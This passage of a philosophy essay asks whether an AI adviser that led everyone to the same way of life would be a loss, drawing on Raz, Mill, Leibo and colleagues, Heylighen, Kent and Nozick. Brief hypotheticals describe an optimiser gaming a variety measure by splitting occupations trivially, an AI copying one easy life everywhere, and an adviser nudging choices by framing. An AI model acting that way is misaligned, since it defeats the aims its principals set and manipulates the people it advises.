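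Pluralists can accept all of this. They can hold that midwifery and composing are incommensurable and still think some lives are better than others. Raz thought that a person needs a range of good options to live autonomously, but that bad options add nothing. If a society has ten equally common ways of life and the four that depend on cruelty end, the effective number of ways of life falls from 10 to 6, which is a clear improvement. If it then falls from 6 to 1, pluralists have a reason to object, because five good ways of life have disappeared.

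Pluralism therefore doesn't imply that every existing way of life should survive. People may abandon a craft because it ruins their lungs, or a village because its children want to leave. Even a harmless custom can end without anyone doing wrong, although something of value may be lost with it.

Monists don't have to welcome sameness either. Mill, a utilitarian, counted the free development of individuality among the main elements of well-being. People also differ in what makes them happy, so a monist adviser that knew them well might direct Ruth to the maternity ward and her sister to the conservatoire.

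The second half of premise 5 says that the gains from better decisions do not outweigh the loss. If pluralism is right and a society's variety and its people's health are incommensurable, neither outweighs the other. Premise 5 would then be true, but people would still have no decisive reason to stop delegating. Chang's comparison of extremes also applies, since a cure for cancer is worth more than a few local styles of hat even if health and variety are different goods. Defenders of premise 5 therefore need to show that the loss of variety would be large.

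### Whether reasonable people would come to agree

Another argument that sameness is not a loss is that well-informed, rational people would eventually agree on values anyway, so a superintelligence that led them there would only save them time.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that much thinking about AI safety rests on an unstated assumption that better thinking would remove most disagreements. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they say the opinions are their own. Their main example is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This treats present disagreements largely as mistakes. Leibo and colleagues see the appeal, since it would give AI something objectively correct to aim at.

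They make several points against it:

- The assumption is optional. Mathematicians get different but consistent geometries depending on what they assume about parallel lines. In the same way, researchers can work out a theory of AI safety that takes disagreement to be permanent.
- Some disagreements seem to survive more education, more information and more time to think. For example, people disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need or rewards for effort.
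- People learn many customs without knowing why they work. Communities punish people for breaking pointless rules as well as important ones, so their members can't easily tell which rules matter.
- Trying to impose a single vision can become coercive, because it treats people who don't fit the vision as unreasonable.

The philosopher Richard Rorty said that moral progress is more like sewing a huge, many-coloured quilt than like seeing something true more clearly. Conventions and institutions hold the quilt together. Drivers with different destinations obey the same traffic laws, and people accept rulings they dislike when they think the court is legitimate. Rival parties in a parliament can pass laws without agreeing on values.

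Lasting disagreement is weaker evidence against rational convergence than it appears, because the claim is about people with ample time, full information and no bias, and nobody has ever lived in those conditions. People have also come to agree on some moral questions that once divided them, including slavery. But if everyone agreed after decades of consulting one AI, that wouldn't prove rational convergence either, because the AI might simply have persuaded them. A better test would be to give ten separate communities advisers with different origins and see whether the communities independently reached the same values.

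Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that people will come to agree on facts, because some communities accept repeatable tests as evidence while others rely on sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. Defenders of premise 5 don't need to dispute that people could agree on facts. A superintelligence could establish how many composers earn a living without settling whether Ruth should become one. The paper later distinguishes disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.

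They reply to the charge of relativism that every society, whatever its values, needs institutions that keep conflict under control, and that researchers can study rigorously which institutions do this. The reply is fair, but it shows only that people can live together without becoming alike, not that they would lose anything by becoming alike.

Even if rational convergence is true, people wouldn't necessarily live the same way. Perfectly rational people might all agree that care and creativity are both basic goods, and that neither of Ruth's careers is better than the other. They would have the same values, but some would become midwives and others composers. Convergence would make their lives alike only if they all agreed that one kind of life was best for everyone.

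### Many values inside one mind

Heylighen doubts that a superintelligence would have such a ranking. He argues that value pluralism keeps intelligence adaptive, and he bases this on how values evolved. Natural selection gave animals many separate mechanisms for judging what is good or bad for them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous, and a cracking twig makes it stop eating and run. No part of the animal adds these signals into one total. The signals often conflict, and Heylighen thinks this is useful because each mechanism keeps the others from going to extremes, and any of them can take over when circumstances change.

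He adds that an agent with a single goal would have far too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would face 30⁶⁰ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Having many values helps an agent ignore most possibilities by directing its attention to what matters now.

The chess example also counts against him. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they beat every human player without checking every sequence of moves, by roughly estimating which positions are promising. So a single goal doesn't have to paralyse an optimiser, although the real world is much less orderly than a chessboard.

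More importantly, Heylighen's argument is about several values within one agent. A superintelligence could balance care, creativity, safety and fifty other values, and still advise everyone like Ruth to become a midwife. A society of near-identical people would also satisfy his argument, as long as each person had many values. To get from his argument to premise 5, one would have to show that a society needs different people to stand up for different values, as an animal needs both hunger and fear.

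### Variety as an end in itself

It is hard to tell whether people value variety for itself, because in real life it nearly always has some use. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) describes a case in which variety has no such use. Suppose several young people are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact, and researchers can scan their brains and continue their lives as conscious software. The researchers can run the same life of one person, Alice, many times, or run the lives of many different people once each. All the lives would be equally good, none would affect the outside world, and no copy of Alice would be aware of the others.

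If the values of lives simply add up, a thousand copies of Alice's life are worth as much as a thousand different lives. The copies would also be easier to create, since the researchers would need only one scan. Kent describes two views that resist this conclusion: replication futility, on which running Alice's life again adds nothing, and replication inferiority, on which a repeat adds something but less than a new person's life would. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people.

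A simple formula shows how much depends on which view is right. If the first life is worth 1 and every repeat is worth r, then N copies are worth:

total = 1 + (N − 1)r

Under replication futility, r is 0 and a thousand copies are worth 1. If r is 0.9, they are worth about 900, compared with 1,000 for a thousand different lives. But if each copy's life were 12 per cent better, the copies would be worth about 1,008, more than the different lives. So someone who thinks variety is good in itself still has to say how good it is compared with other things.

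Kent then argues that near copies of a life should count for roughly as much as exact copies. Briefly seeing a slightly different shade of red can hardly turn a worthless repeat of Alice's life into a valuable new one. This matters for what people tell an AI to do. If they ask it to create as many good lives as possible, it may find the one that is easiest to run and copy it everywhere. If they add that identical lives don't count separately, it may run tiny variations on that life. To prevent this, people would need a measure of how different two lives are and a rule for valuing whole groups of lives, and Kent doesn't claim to have either.

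As Kent notes, the intuition against copying Alice may come from a sense of justice rather than a concern for variety, because Alice gets a thousand lives while Bob and the others die. Nobody is left out in that way when living people become alike. If Ruth and her neighbours all become midwives, each still has her own life.

Kent also warns strongly against using these ideas to judge living people. He thinks it plausible that any sensible measure would treat any two living people as infinitely different, and that arguments to the contrary may be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise groups that somebody dislikes. The thousandth midwife's life is worth no less because 999 others resemble it. Anyone who thinks variety is good in itself should therefore say that it makes the society as a whole better, not that it makes each person more valuable.

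### A perfect adviser and a variety machine

An imaginary adviser knows everybody perfectly, never lies and never pressures anyone. Machines do all the work people don't want to do. Everyone asks the adviser how to live and freely follows its advice, which turns out to be the same for all of them. They live quietly and care for others, in the same kind of house with the same kind of garden. Ruth becomes a midwife, nobody becomes a composer, and nobody regrets this.

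If an AI adviser led everyone to the same kind of life, and that life really was the best one for each person, it would be difficult to say what had gone wrong. Mill might object that people weren't using their own judgement, but they could have studied the adviser's reasons and agreed with them. The only remaining objection would be that variety is good in itself, and many people would find that a poor reason to give anyone a worse life.

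If composing is on a par with midwifery, an honest adviser would have told Ruth that neither career was better. Millions of people in her position might still all have chosen care, but that would be an extraordinary coincidence. More likely, the adviser favoured care in some way, perhaps by always describing it first. A pluralist can therefore doubt whether an adviser that led everyone to the same life could be perfect.

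A series of free choices can also leave later generations with fewer good options, even if none of the choices harms anybody at the time. Raz argued that many options exist only because other people keep up the practices behind them. Ruth can become a composer because there are teachers, orchestras and audiences. If everyone chooses care, her granddaughter will still be free to write music but may find nobody to learn from and nobody who wants to listen. AI could teach her and play her symphonies, but it couldn't easily supply a public that cared about them.

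In the opposite hypothetical case, a government tells an optimiser to make its 60 million citizens as different as possible. The optimiser lists 20,000 occupations and assigns 3,000 people to each, with no right to refuse. Ruth becomes a composer because the country is short of composers, and her neighbour becomes a lighthouse keeper. The effective number of occupations is 20,000, the highest the list allows. Real countries score lower because they need far more nurses than lighthouse keepers.

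This society has plenty of variety, but its people don't direct their own lives. It has also lost its dynamic order, because people no longer adjust to one another. In an ordinary country, a shortage of composers would raise their fees. Some musicians would then start to compose, and somebody might open a school to teach them. Here the optimiser fills the gap before anyone can respond. The dynamic order would be lost even if everyone enjoyed their work.

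The optimiser might not even produce the kind of variety the government wanted. Heylighen describes how a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. For example, when universities judge scientists by the number of papers they publish, scientists tend to split their results into many thin papers. An optimiser that had to increase the number of occupations could similarly divide midwives into those who work on Mondays and those who work on Tuesdays.

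A gentler version would try to persuade people and let them refuse. But if the optimiser told Ruth to compose because the country needed more variety, it would be asking her to serve an aim that wasn't hers. If it told her that composing was better for her, it would be lying, because neither career is better for her than the other. People who want variety for the sake of freedom therefore have little reason to make variety an objective. They would do better to protect the conditions in which people can choose differently, and accept whatever variety results.

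### Many communities with free exit

Robert Nozick proposed conditions of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Avery Fox White explains the proposal in Royer and Matei's essay collection *Open Society Unresolved* (2023). Nozick imagined a framework in which people form many communities, each with its own way of life. Anyone can join a community that will admit them, leave it, or start a new one. Communities need not be liberal internally, and some may be socialist or strictly religious. A minimal state stops them from using force against one another and from holding members who want to leave.

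Nozick gave two reasons for this. First, people differ so much in temperament, interests and ambitions that no single community is likely to be ideal for all of them. Second, even if there were one correct list of goods, people would weigh them differently, so each could look for the community closest to their own balance. Ruth could move to a town of musicians, and someone with the same gifts who cared more about nursing could move elsewhere.

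Nozick also distinguished two ways of finding a good society. A design device means working out the best arrangement from principles, while a filter device means starting with many arrangements and discarding those that fail. In the framework, people filter communities by moving, since a community ends when everyone leaves it. Nozick made fun of design by imagining cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. A superintelligence would be a much better designer than the cavemen, but as White notes, Nozick also allowed that ways of life people once rejected might appeal to them later. That is a reason not to settle on one design, however good it looks.

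The framework keeps variety possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every community asks the same AI how to organise itself, Ruth may be free to choose among a thousand towns that are much the same. People might also all move to one kind of community because they like it best. Nozick wouldn't object to that, as long as they could still leave.

Even with a right to leave, Ruth needs money, somewhere to live, and a community that will admit her. If she grew up in a place that taught girls nothing but nursing, she may not know that composing is a career. White doubts that people could use their rights to leave and to found communities without help from the state, and suggests something like a basic income.

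A superintelligence could provide some of this help. It could tell Ruth about other communities, arrange her journey and protect her if someone tried to stop her, and communities would find it hard to overpower. But whoever enforces the framework has to decide what counts as force, such as whether it includes a monastery asking its members to take vows for life, or a community using its own AI to persuade people to stay. Some disputes also cross the borders between communities. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups that seek rules binding people with other priorities. An enforcer that rules on all such cases makes many value judgements for everybody.

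Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) claim in *How AI Fails Us* that pursuing autonomous AI that surpasses people necessarily centralises decisions. Their evidence is mainly about who builds AI. They say that Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in one year to develop GPT-3, with a staff of about 150, and infer that few groups so small have ever directed so much capital. This is a good reason to worry about who would control the enforcer of a framework, but it doesn't show that the enforcer must decide everything within that framework. A constitutional court, for example, can protect people's right to choose a career without choosing one for them.

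How much the enforcer leaves to communities depends on whether it is an optimiser. If people told it to maximise freedom of exit, it might close the monastery because vows make people reluctant to leave, and discourage a small community from speaking its own language because that makes moving harder. It would gradually redesign every community and become the single decider that the framework was supposed to avoid. An enforcer that acted only when someone used force or blocked an exit would leave much more to the communities. Kloumann and Tygert favour this general approach because they think setting boundaries can be more robust than optimising an objective when people disagree.

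Even a restrained enforcer would make the final decision on where those boundaries lie, and people could leave any community but not the framework. The framework would also take many decisions away from voters. As White points out, there would be no national policy on immigration or religious practice, so the will of the majority would matter very little. Dividing the work among several enforcers, with human courts to settle their disagreements, would keep any one of them from deciding alone. It would also make enforcement slower and less consistent, so someone being kept from leaving a community might prefer the single superintelligence.
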